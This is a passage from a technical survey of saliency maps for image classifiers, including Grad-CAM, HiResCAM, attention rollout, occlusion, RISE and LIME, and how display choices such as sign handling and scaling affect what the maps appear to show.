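Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping, or CAM, for networks that end in a particular way. The last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, and a step called global average pooling reduces each one to a single number, its average. The class score is a weighted sum of these averages:

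*S* = *w*₁ × avg(*A*₁) + *w*₂ × avg(*A*₂) + …

Here *A*₁ is the first feature map and *w*₁ is its weight for the class. Every class has its own set of weights.

The result is the same if the weighting comes before the averaging. Multiplying each feature map by its weight and adding the maps cell by cell gives the class activation map:

*M*(*x*, *y*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ × *A*ₖ(*x*, *y*)

Zhou and colleagues set the usual added constant to zero, so the average of *M* over all its cells is exactly the class score. *M* therefore shows contributions to that score, measured against a baseline in which every cell of the last layer is zero. A black photograph may not produce this baseline, because the constants inside the network can still activate cells.

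The maps differ clearly between classes. In a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marked the rounded top and the map for "palace" marked the flat part below it.

CAM works only if global average pooling comes directly before the class scores. VGG, a widely used network, ends in fully connected layers instead, in which every output has a separate weight for every input. To apply CAM to VGG, Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers and retrain the network, and its top-5 classification error rose from 11.4% to 12.2%.

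### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues removed this restriction by using gradients in place of the classifier's weights. Their method, Grad-CAM, has five steps:

1. Run the network on the photograph and keep the feature maps of one convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map to get its weight.
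4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results, and replace negative values with zero.
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph.

With *Z* cells in each feature map, the weight of map *k* and the final value at each cell are

αₖ = (1/*Z*) × Σ ∂*S*/∂*A*ₖ(*x*, *y*)

*L*(*x*, *y*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × *A*ₖ(*x*, *y*))

where the sum in the first formula runs over all the cells. If the network ends in global average pooling, the gradient is *w*ₖ/*Z* at every cell of the last layer's map *k*. Grad-CAM then gives the same map as CAM, apart from the overall scale and the removal of negative values.

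Suppose a layer has two 2×2 feature maps. The first responds to fur and has a value of 4 in the top-left cell, where the dog is. The second responds to smooth round shapes and has a value of 5 in the bottom-right cell, where the ball is. All other cells are zero. For the class "dog", the fur map has a weight of 0.5 and the round-shape map has a weight of −0.4.

| | Top left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|
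| Fur map × 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Round-shape map × −0.4 | 0 | −2 |
| Sum | 2 | −2 |
| After removing negative values | 2 | 0 |

The finished map has one bright corner, over the dog. If the gradients are the same in every cell and the score has no added constant, the dog score is 2 − 2 = 0. A photograph of the same dog without the ball would score 2 but have an identical map. The map omits the evidence against the class, even though that evidence cancels all the evidence for it.

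Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because these are likely to belong to other objects in the photograph. When they used the maps to draw boxes around objects, this step reduced the error from 74.98% to 59.65%. That is a good reason to remove negative values when locating the dog, but a weaker reason when explaining the dog score, because the ball's −2 affects that score as much as the fur's 2.

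Grad-CAM can also show the regions that count against a class, which the ordinary map leaves out. Reversing the sign of every gradient changes the weights to −0.5 and 0.4, and the map then shows 2 at the bottom right and nothing at the top left. Selvaraju and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation, because removing the marked regions should make the network more confident in the class.

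Software rescales each Grad-CAM map to its own maximum, so a class with a near-zero probability can have as vivid a map as the top-scoring class. In one experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" one of about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They present this result as robustness to such tampering.

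Grad-CAM has nevertheless helped find real faults. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search, and it classified 82% of a more balanced test set correctly. The maps were bright on faces and hairstyles, which prompted the researchers to check the training pictures. They found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, an imbalance that a simple count would have revealed even without the maps. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

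### Why the bright areas are smooth blobs

For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the last feature maps often have 14 by 14 or 7 by 7 cells. Each cell stands for a block 16 or 32 pixels wide, which can contain a whole small ball. Software usually enlarges the map to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which places each cell's value at the centre of its block and blends neighbouring values in between.

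In the two-by-two example, the enlarged map has a value of 1 halfway between the centres of the top-left and top-right cells. In the middle of the photograph, its value is 0.5, the average of all four cells. The highlighting therefore spreads over blocks whose own value is zero. The soft edge of a Grad-CAM blob comes only from this enlargement, whereas the blur in a gaze heat map allows for tracker error and the size of the fovea.

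The grid also limits how precisely a map can locate an object. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, estimate how many cells an object covers by multiplying its share of the picture by the number of cells in the grid. An object that fills 2% of the picture covers about one cell of a 7 by 7 grid and about four of a 14 by 14 grid. The brightest point of an enlarged map always lies at the centre of a cell, so it can miss a small object between two centres, however good the weights are. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that an object should cover at least four cells, two in each direction.

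Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that the grid can matter more than the method. They drew boxes from CAM maps of GoogLeNet, which has a 7 by 7 grid, and got a top-5 localisation error of 49.3%, compared with 50.6% for gradient maps of the same network. They then removed some of GoogLeNet's late layers to get a 14 by 14 grid, added one new layer and retrained the network. CAM's error fell to 43.0%, although the altered network was slightly worse at naming objects.

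Using a much earlier layer would give a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps became steadily worse at locating objects in earlier layers. Cells in those layers respond to local details such as edges rather than to parts of objects.

### A cell responds to more than its own patch

Each convolution combines neighbouring cells of the layer before, so after many layers a cell can respond to an area of the image, called its receptive field, that is much larger than the block of pixels beneath it. Enlarging the grid still treats each cell as a description of that block.

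Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, provide a way to measure the difference. They trained a version of VGG with a 14 by 14 grid, but permanently set to zero all the weights from the bottom nine rows of cells to the class scores. Those rows lie over 64% of the photograph, yet only the bottom 24% could not affect the scores, because the five remaining rows of cells, which lie over the top 80 rows of pixels, can respond to pixels as far down as row 170.

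A dog's paw at row 150 could therefore raise the score through a cell drawn near the top of the photograph. The map would then be bright in the wrong place, even if every value on the grid were correct.

### The objection to averaging

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) argues that some values on the grid are not correct either. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, but the network may use the same feature differently in different places. The two-by-two example below illustrates the problem with the same feature maps and average gradients as before, but with gradients that vary between cells.

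| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, fur map | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient, round-shape map | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | |

This network ignores fur at the top left, where the gradient is zero, and a round shape at the bottom right raises the score. Grad-CAM marks the corner that has no effect on the score and leaves dark the corner that produces all of it. HiResCAM, the method that Draelos and Carin propose, skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

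*H*(*x*, *y*) = Σₖ (∂*S*/∂*A*ₖ(*x*, *y*)) × *A*ₖ(*x*, *y*)

This is gradient × input, applied to a layer inside the network instead of to the pixels. If the network has only one fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer, the values of *H* at that convolutional layer add up to the class score, apart from a constant. Draelos and Carin prove that in this case HiResCAM marks only cells that the score depends on. Their proof doesn't cover earlier layers or networks with several fully connected layers, such as the original VGG.

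Taimeskhanov and colleagues used the masked network to measure how large the error can be. They made 100 pictures, each joining parts of two photographs of the same kind of animal, with one animal in the strip that the network could not use. For each map, they divided the square root of the sum of squared values in the strip by the same quantity for the whole map. A map that is dark in the strip scores 0, and an evenly bright one would score 0.49.

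| Method | How it weights a feature map | Score in the unseen strip |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 0.23 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average of positive gradients, adjusted for how the slopes change | 0.29 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, counting active cells more | 0.24 |
| Score-CAM | Class score when the feature map masks the photograph | 0.20 |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in the score when the feature map is set to zero | 0.21 |
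| Eigen-CAM | No class involved: the main pattern shared by the feature maps | 0.52 |
| HiResCAM | A separate gradient for each cell | 0.00 |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM also mark the strip, although they use no gradients. The error therefore comes from using one weight for a whole feature map, however a method obtains that weight. HiResCAM's zero follows from the design of the test, because the gradient is zero wherever the weights are zero. HiResCAM also wrongly leaves the bottom 61% of every picture blank, although the network can use more than half of that area.

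The dispute matters less for many common networks. In ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, the last convolutional layer feeds global average pooling, so every cell in a feature map has the same gradient. Draelos and Carin point out that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then produce identical maps at that layer. To compare the methods on ordinary photographs, they had to build variants of ResNet and DenseNet without the pooling.

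On those variants, crowd workers judged the Grad-CAM maps to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. With the ResNet variant, Grad-CAM maps also overlapped the true outlines of objects slightly better (31.8% against 29.1%). Draelos and Carin do not count this in Grad-CAM's favour, because if a network recognises trains by their tracks, its map should mark the tracks. They also show chest scans in which HiResCAM marks the lungs for a lung abnormality, while Grad-CAM marks the heart or the body wall.

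Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, partly defends averaging the gradients. Gradients in deep networks can be noisy or close to zero, whereas feature maps reliably keep the layout of the photograph, so averaging the gradients preserves more of what the feature maps contain. But Cai also treats the cells as players who share the class score, and shows that HiResCAM's values are the fair shares if the score changes linearly. Grad-CAM may lose this property.

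Noise is a reasonable concern in earlier layers, where a gradient is the product of many steps. The concern does not apply to the case that Draelos and Carin's proof covers, because the gradients there are the weights of the final layer, and averaging them can only discard information. For networks with several fully connected layers, neither method has a guarantee, so the choice is less clear.

### Keeping the main patterns: SVD-Fusion CAM

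Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose SVD-Fusion CAM, a method between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. They arrange the gradients in a table with one row for each grid cell and one column for each feature map. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the table into a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. Each pattern combines one layout over the grid with one mixture of feature maps. SVD-Fusion CAM keeps only the strongest few patterns and uses their sum in place of the full gradients. Keeping every pattern would give HiResCAM, while Grad-CAM replaces every column with its average.

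In the two-by-two example, the strongest pattern accounts for 86% of the table's sum of squares. It produces a map with 1.5 at the top left and 3.3 at the bottom right, compared with 0 and 5 for HiResCAM. Most of the brightness is now in the correct corner, but the simplification has put some back at the top left, which does not affect the score.

The method's other change is to combine maps from two layers, one with a finer grid. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested it on brain scans with tumours and on everyday photographs. They measured lift, which is the share of the map's brightness that falls inside the target divided by the target's share of the picture. An evenly bright map has a lift of 1.

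| Weighting, same single layer | Brain scans | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.65 | 1.53 |
| HiResCAM | 2.02 | 1.63 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 2.19 | 1.72 |

With both layers, the full method's lift on the brain scans was 14.4% higher than HiResCAM's. Adding the finer layer helped mainly with small targets. The share of pictures in which the map's brightest point fell inside the target rose by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest.

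These results show that the maps are better at finding tumours, but not that they are better explanations. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prove that their simplified table reproduces small changes in the score at least as well as any other table with the same number of patterns. Grad-CAM's table has one pattern, so the proof covers it when theirs also keeps only one. By the same standard, HiResCAM has no error. On real pictures, the five strongest patterns held only 63% to 69% of the gradients' total sum of squares, so the method discards much of what the classifier's score responds to. The researchers also chose the method's settings by how well the maps matched the marked targets. If a classifier relied on something outside the tumour, a method tuned this way might hide it.

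### Attention weights in vision transformers

A vision transformer uses tokens instead of convolutional feature maps. It cuts the photograph into patches, for example 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token, which is a list of numbers. Many such networks add a class token, which gathers information from the patches layer by layer. The last step computes all the class scores from the class token.

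In each layer, every token computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The key determines how strongly other tokens draw on it, and the value is the content they receive. A token with query *q* gives token *j* the attention weight

*a*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q* · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

where *k*ⱼ is token *j*'s key, the dot multiplies the two lists item by item and adds the products, *d* is the length of the lists, and the sum runs over all the tokens. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The token then receives the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ, and adds it to what it already holds. Each layer has several sets of queries, keys and values, called heads, working in parallel.

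The simplest way to make a map is to take the class token's attention weights in the last layer, average them over the heads, lay them out on the 14 by 14 grid of patches and enlarge the result. The map looks like a class activation map, but it is the same for every class because the network computes its attention weights before any class score. The numbers that distinguish "dog" from "tennis ball" enter only at the last step.

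Raw attention weights also leave out the values, the content that the tokens pass on. Suppose the class token gives a weight of 0.7 to a patch showing the ball and 0.3 to one showing the dog. The table shows how much each patch's value would change two class scores per unit of attention.

| | Ball patch | Dog patch |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Effect of its value on the "dog" score | 0 | 10 |
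| Contribution to "dog" | 0 | 3 |
| Effect of its value on the "tennis ball" score | 5 | −2 |
| Contribution to "tennis ball" | 3.5 | −0.6 |

The raw attention map is brighter on the ball than on the dog for both classes, even though the ball patch contributes nothing to the "dog" score. Because attention weights are never negative, the map also cannot show that the dog patch lowers the "tennis ball" score.

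### Attention rollout

A further problem is that tokens mix. By the last layer, the token that began as the ball patch may mostly hold information from the dog patch, but a raw attention map still places its weight on the ball. Attention rollout traces the information back through all the layers. If *T* is a layer's table of attention weights, averaged over the heads, and *I* is the table in which each token attends only to itself, rollout computes

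*B* = ½ × (*T* + *I*)

for each layer and multiplies the results together, from the last layer back to the first. The *I* stands for the content that a token already holds and keeps.

In the first layer of an example two-layer network, the ball token draws 80% of its new content from the dog token and 20% from itself, while the class token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the class token attends only to the ball token, so that layer's raw attention map gives the ball 1 and the dog 0. In the first layer's *B*, the ball token is 0.6 ball and 0.4 dog. The second layer's *B* halves the class token's attention to the ball token, so rollout gives the ball 0.3 and the dog 0.2.

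Rollout corrects some of the misplaced brightness, but it assumes that old and new content always count equally, which need not be true in real networks. It also uses only attention weights, so its map is the same for every class and, like a raw attention map, leaves out the values.

### Relevance for one class

To make the map specific to a class, a method has to start from that class's score. One approach multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight. In the ball-and-dog table, the gradients for "dog" are 0 and 10, so the products are 0 and 3, which equal the contributions. For "tennis ball", the products are 3.5 and −0.6. Unlike the raw weight, the gradient depends on both the class and the value.

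For a network with many layers, class-specific methods usually apply this step in each layer, replace negative products with zero, average over the heads, and then combine the layers much as rollout does. Replacing negative products with zero has the same effect as in Grad-CAM, so the dog's −0.6 disappears from the map for "tennis ball". Some methods use layer-wise relevance propagation in place of the attention weights, or carry relevance all the way back to the patches.

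Stefani and colleagues compared their relevance maps of vision transformers with maps of convolutional networks made by Grad-CAM and two related methods. They describe the convolutional networks' maps as more diffuse and the transformers' as more detailed. The mapping methods may explain part of that difference, since Grad-CAM would spread brightness over a coarse grid even if the network relied on a small detail.

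## Maps made by hiding parts of the image

A simple way to find out whether a classifier relies on a dog's face is to cover the face and run the classifier again. Several kinds of map are made by repeating this experiment many times. They differ in how much of the image is hidden at once, what replaces the hidden part, and what is recorded.

### Sliding a grey square

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a network recognises an object itself or guesses from its surroundings. They moved a grey square across a photograph, ran the network at each position, and wrote the probability of the correct class at that position on a map. This method is known as occlusion. Most later versions plot the drop instead, so that important places are bright. Stefani and colleagues define it with the class score, *S*:

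drop = *S*(photograph) − *S*(photograph with the region covered)

One of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs shows a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the network's top prediction changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to a wheel. A strong activation inside the network therefore does not prove that the score depends on it.

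Unlike an ordinary Grad-CAM map, an occlusion map can also show evidence against the class. If covering a region raises the class score, the drop recorded for that region is negative.

The size of the square limits the map's detail. A 64-pixel square overlaps a 20-pixel ball at positions spanning about 84 pixels, so the ball appears on the map as a blot several times its real width. A very small square gives a sharper map but may hide so little of the object that the score hardly changes. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found that 35 pixels was a good compromise.

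### Averaging over random masks

Occlusion hides one place at a time. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide about half of the photograph at once, in thousands of random patterns. A pixel's brightness is the average class probability over the masks that leave the pixel visible:

*R*(*x*) ≈ (1 / *pN*) × Σⱼ *f*(*I* × *M*ⱼ) × *M*ⱼ(*x*)

*I* is the photograph, and *M*ⱼ is mask *j*, which is 1 where the photograph is visible and 0 where it is blacked out. *f* is the probability of the class, *N* is the number of masks, and *p* is the chance that a mask shows a given pixel, here one half.

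Suppose the probability of "dog" is 0.9 whenever the dog's head is visible and 0.1 otherwise. In a RISE map, the head then gets a brightness of 0.9. A patch of grass gets 0.5, because half of the masks that show the grass also show the head. The grass has no effect on the classifier, so only the differences in brightness between places are informative.

Hiding each pixel independently would give too many possible masks, and the speckle could disturb the classifier in odd ways. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore draw each mask on a grid of 7 by 7 cells, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the photograph, and shift it randomly. The enlarged masks have soft edges, where pixels are dimmed instead of black. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that each pixel's value is an exact average over the masks that leave it visible only if this softening is ignored.

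One network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" was bright on a black sheep, and the map for "sheep" was bright on the white ones. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep. They also show cases where RISE fails because random variation between masks leaves bright noise in the background.

### Fitting a local linear model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME imitates the classifier with a much simpler formula that only has to work for variations of one photograph. It proceeds in four steps:

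1. Divide the photograph into segments of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Grey out random combinations of segments and record the class probability for each.
3. Give more weight to the versions that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the probability from which segments are visible.

The fit minimises

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

where the sum runs over the altered pictures *z*, *f* is the classifier's probability, *g* is the simple formula's prediction, and π(*z*) is the weight for closeness. The brightness of a segment is its weight in *g*, or roughly how much showing it adds to the probability. To keep the result readable, Ribeiro and colleagues limited the formula to ten segments in their photograph examples.

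LIME can't explain some classifiers by greying out segments. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", for example, no combination of grey segments will reveal that the tint is responsible. A weighted sum also fits badly if the segments' effects depend strongly on each other. Ribeiro and colleagues, who describe both limits, suggest showing users the fitting error, which gives some warning of a bad fit.

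### Searching for the smallest mask

A program can search for the best mask instead of trying masks at random. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) describes two versions of this search. In the deletion game, the program looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the score fall sharply, and in the preservation game, it looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is removed. In both, it starts from a rough mask and improves it step by step, using the gradient of the score with respect to the mask.

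For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the deletion mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi checked by hand that blurring the spoon lowered the probability of "chocolate sauce" more than blurring the jar did. The training pictures for this class also seemed to contain more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a truck, another method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of the correct class from 0.717 to 0.850.

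An unconstrained search can find masks that change the network's output without hiding the evidence. One of Fong and Vedaldi's early masks added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp shapes to the sky while leaving the pole it was supposed to delete. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem by using a coarse mask, penalising ragged shapes and shifting the mask slightly at each step.

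Their search also needs a weight for mask size relative to the change in score, and this weight has no natural value. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the area instead. They find the highest-scoring mask at 5%, 10%, 20% and so on of the picture's area, then choose the smallest area that reaches a target score. For one photograph of a porcupine, the classifier gave a higher score to the best 15% with the rest blurred than to the whole photograph.

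*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAMS, a method that avoids this by penalising both the size of the mask and any change in the output, up or down. The researchers tried it on a photograph of an ice-cream sundae to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". The mask for "ice cream" kept about 1.6% of the picture, mostly on the white scoop. When they changed only the class, to "chocolate sauce", the mask moved to the brown sauce and kept about 1.4%.

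### Necessary and sufficient evidence

In the earlier saturation example, min(1, *a* + *b*) at (1, 1), the dog score stays at 1 when either patch of fur is hidden and only the other is visible. Each patch is therefore sufficient for that score, and neither is necessary.

The table adds a patch of grass that does not affect the score. In the table, hiding a patch sets its value to zero. For RISE, each patch is visible half the time. For LIME, all combinations have equal weight and the formula includes a constant.

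| Method | What brightness measures | Fur *a* | Fur *b* | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Drop in the score when the patch is hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RISE | Average score when the patch is visible | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| LIME | Weight in a local linear model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Preservation mask | Membership of a smallest sufficient set | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion mask | Membership of a smallest set whose removal brings the score to zero | 1 | 1 | 0 |

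Occlusion distinguishes the fur from the grass only if the square is large enough to cover both patches of fur. LIME's weights depend on how local the fit is. If each hidden patch makes a picture count a tenth as much in the fit, the weights for the two fur patches each fall from 0.5 to about 0.09, because the fit then relies mostly on pictures in which at least one of them is still visible.

The preservation mask keeps one patch of fur but could just as well have kept the other. A dark area in such a mask may therefore contain evidence as good as the evidence in the bright area. In photographs of several similar objects, such as a basket of strawberries, SEAMS masks tend to keep only one or a few. Trędowicz and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour for a method designed to find evidence that is enough for the classification.

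They also compared masks from two networks, a vision transformer and a convolutional network. The area that both masks kept was only about 13% of the area that at least one kept, compared with about 60% for repeated runs on the same network. They conclude that the two networks rely on different evidence. The comparison supports this, but every run starts from the same uniform mask and only the random distortions differ, so the repeats may not reveal all the sufficient sets a single network has.

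A map can also show a smallest set of pixels that is both sufficient and necessary, which *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) calls a "complete explanation". In the fur example, this set is the two patches together, since the score stays high when either one is hidden but not when both are. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, compute such sets by running the classifier on altered pictures, without using its gradients.

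These maps should leave out evidence that the classifier never uses. In *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018) imagine pictures made of two identical halves. Two classifiers could be equally accurate even if one used only the left half and the other only the right. To find all the useful evidence, Żołna and colleagues train a single mask-maker against many versions of a classifier. This suits a doctor who wants to see every sign of a disease, but the map no longer explains any one classifier.

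### What to put in the hole

Whatever replaces a hidden region acts as a baseline, so the choice of fill changes the question that the map answers.

A grey fill covers the region with a flat grey shape, which removes all the detail but adds new edges. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may detect a balloon if the visible pixels form an oval on a plain background.

A blurred fill tests whether the classifier depends on fine detail. The broad colours and shapes remain, so a blurred lawn still looks like a lawn. Petsiuk and colleagues found that blurring small regions has little effect on a good classifier, which can usually rely on the surroundings and the remaining traces.

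Inpainting software fills the hole with plausible content, so it tests how the classifier responds when something else that could have been there replaces the hidden part. If the hole covers the ball, the software may paint grass. If it covers only one of the dog's ears, the software may paint another ear, and the score will hardly change even if the classifier relies on ears. Żołna and colleagues use inpainting to check their masks, because it should produce only background if a mask has removed the whole object.

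Trędowicz and colleagues compared grey and blur by keeping the pixels that SEAMS had selected, on average about 1.7% of the picture, and filling the rest with one or the other. The table shows the probability of the original class for each fill.

| Photograph | Grey fill | Blurred fill |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 0.341 | 0.932 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 0.261 | 1.000 |
| Carousel | 0.967 | 0.968 |
| Average of ten photographs | 0.682 | 0.934 |

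During its search, SEAMS uses blur mixed with distorted copies of the photograph. Trędowicz and colleagues say the lower scores with grey measure how much the masks rely on the blurred context, and are not a defect of the search. That is reasonable, but it means the selected pixels of the spaniel are sufficient only together with a blurred picture of the rest. To separate the contribution of the sharp pixels from that of the blur, one would also need the score of the fully blurred photograph. Fong and Vedaldi use such a score as a reference point in this way.

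Another SEAMS experiment shows how much a fill can contribute. The researchers kept 10% of the pixels in each of 100 photographs and filled in the rest by interpolating between them. A vision transformer gave the correct class an average probability of 59% with the SEAMS pixels, 52% with pixels scattered at random, and 14% with a single box of pixels in the centre. The random pixels did well because an even scatter lets the interpolation rebuild much of the picture.

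### Pictures unlike the training data

Photographs with square holes are rare in ordinary training sets, so a classifier's response to them may be a poor guide to how it handles the original photograph. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small patches of photographs and found that the predictions of a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, shifted towards classes such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. This happened even when they removed the least important patches first. With a quarter of the picture hidden, the predictions were mostly unrelated to what remained.

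The problem also affects the maps. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps of the same photographs with eight different fill colours. For the ResNet-50, the top-ranked patches in maps made with two different colours agreed barely more than random selections did.

A vision transformer can avoid this problem because its tokens for hidden patches can be left out, so no fill colour is needed. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer kept its original prediction much longer as more patches were hidden, and when the prediction changed, the new one was usually related to the old one. Its LIME maps also no longer depend on a fill colour. Training convolutional networks on pictures with missing patches reduced the problem, but it also produces a different classifier from the one that needed explaining.

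Transformers have the same problem if the hidden patches are blacked out instead of left out. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant patches changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. An occlusion map of such a network could mark harmless tissue as evidence of a tumour.

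Sridhar and colleagues add a small linear correction to the network's class scores without changing the network itself. They fit the correction so that the prediction for a masked picture matches the prediction for the intact one. This takes little computation, and on several medical datasets it did as well as retraining or better. However, the random masks used for fitting can hide the tumour itself, which can bias the correction towards "tumor" even when no tumour is visible. The map also describes the network and its correction together, so how well it reflects the original network depends on the correction.

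### Model runs and access

Hiding methods take hundreds or thousands of runs through the network, far more than a gradient map needs. The table gives typical run counts for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. The count for the sliding square applies when the square stays inside the picture.

| Method | Runs per map | Needs gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 1 forward and backward | Yes |
| Occlusion, 64-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time | 441 forward | No |
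| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | 50,176 forward | No |
| LIME, as Petsiuk and colleagues ran it | 1,000 forward | No |
| RISE | 4,000 or 8,000 forward | No |
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 300 forward and backward | Yes |
| SEAMS, in its main comparison | 6,000 forward and backward | Yes |

On one graphics card, the SEAMS runs took 49 seconds per photograph, compared with about 1 second for integrated gradients. A shorter search of 600 runs took 5 seconds. Kelly and Chockler report an average of 6 seconds for all their sets on a ResNet-50.

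Occlusion, RISE and LIME need only the classifier's outputs, so they also work on classifiers that aren't neural networks and on those that a company offers over the internet without releasing the weights. Petsiuk and colleagues also applied RISE to a program that writes image captions. For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", they made one map for "horse" and another for "carriage", using the probability of each word in place of a class probability.

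## From numbers to brightness: display choices and readers

Each of these methods produces an array of numbers, which software turns into a picture. The software merges the colour channels, deals with negative values, limits extreme ones, rescales the result, enlarges it if the grid is coarse, and adds colours. These steps can change which part of the photograph looks most important. Captum, a code library from Meta for making classifier saliency maps, has defaults for nearly all of these steps, so a user can get a picture without making any of the choices.

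### Signs and colour channels

Captum adds up each pixel's values for red, green and blue before it deals with signs. If a pixel's red value contributes 0.5 and its green value contributes −0.5, the two cancel, and the pixel looks the same as one that contributes nothing. Simonyan and colleagues' rule drops the signs first and keeps the largest value, so it would give that pixel 0.5. For contribution maps, adding has the advantage that the pixels still sum to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's.

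The next choice is what to do with negative totals. In the earlier four-pixel example, the pixels contributed 0.3, 0.9, −1.0 and 0 to the class score. The table shows four common ways to convert these numbers to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Pixel | Contribution | Positive values only | Absolute values | Lowest to highest | Symmetric around zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
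| *b* | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| *c* | −1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| *d* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Pixel *b* is brightest if the software keeps only positive values. If it takes absolute values, the brightest is *c*, a pixel that lowers the score. The "lowest to highest" column rescales the full range to run from 0 to 1, which puts *d* at 0.53. On a scale from white to red, *d* would be more than half red even though it has no effect on the score.

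Symmetric scaling always places zero at 0.5, which suits a colour scale that runs from blue through white to red. *Visualizing Results*, the guide to another code library called Zennit, recommends this combination. For values where zero has no special meaning, unlike contributions, it says that stretching from lowest to highest works best with a one-colour scale.

Captum takes absolute values by default. Smilkov and colleagues found that this gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs. They suggest this is because a white ball on a dark background may have positive gradients and a dark ball on a bright background negative ones, although the classifier recognises a ball in both. They consider the sign informative for handwritten digits, which are always white in their data. Their argument is about gradients, where the sign shows whether brightening a pixel would raise the score. In a contribution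 map, the sign shows whether the pixel counted for or against the class, so taking absolute values discards more information.

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, warn that absolute values can make the maps of two very different networks look alike. They also found that most negative contributions lie beside positive ones along the same edge, and showing them only adds clutter. Occasionally, though, a whole object counts against the class, which a reader would want to know. Because nobody can tell in advance which kind of negative contribution a map contains, they advise showing experts both signs first and hiding the negative values only if they prove redundant.

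### Clipping extreme values

In most maps, a few pixels have far larger values than the rest. Sundararajan and colleagues made an integrated gradients map for a photograph of a fireboat and scaled each pixel's value in proportion to its contribution. Only about the top 500 pixels were visible, and they held 7.7% of the total contribution. Across 63 images, showing 80% of the total would have taken around 150,000 of a million pixels.

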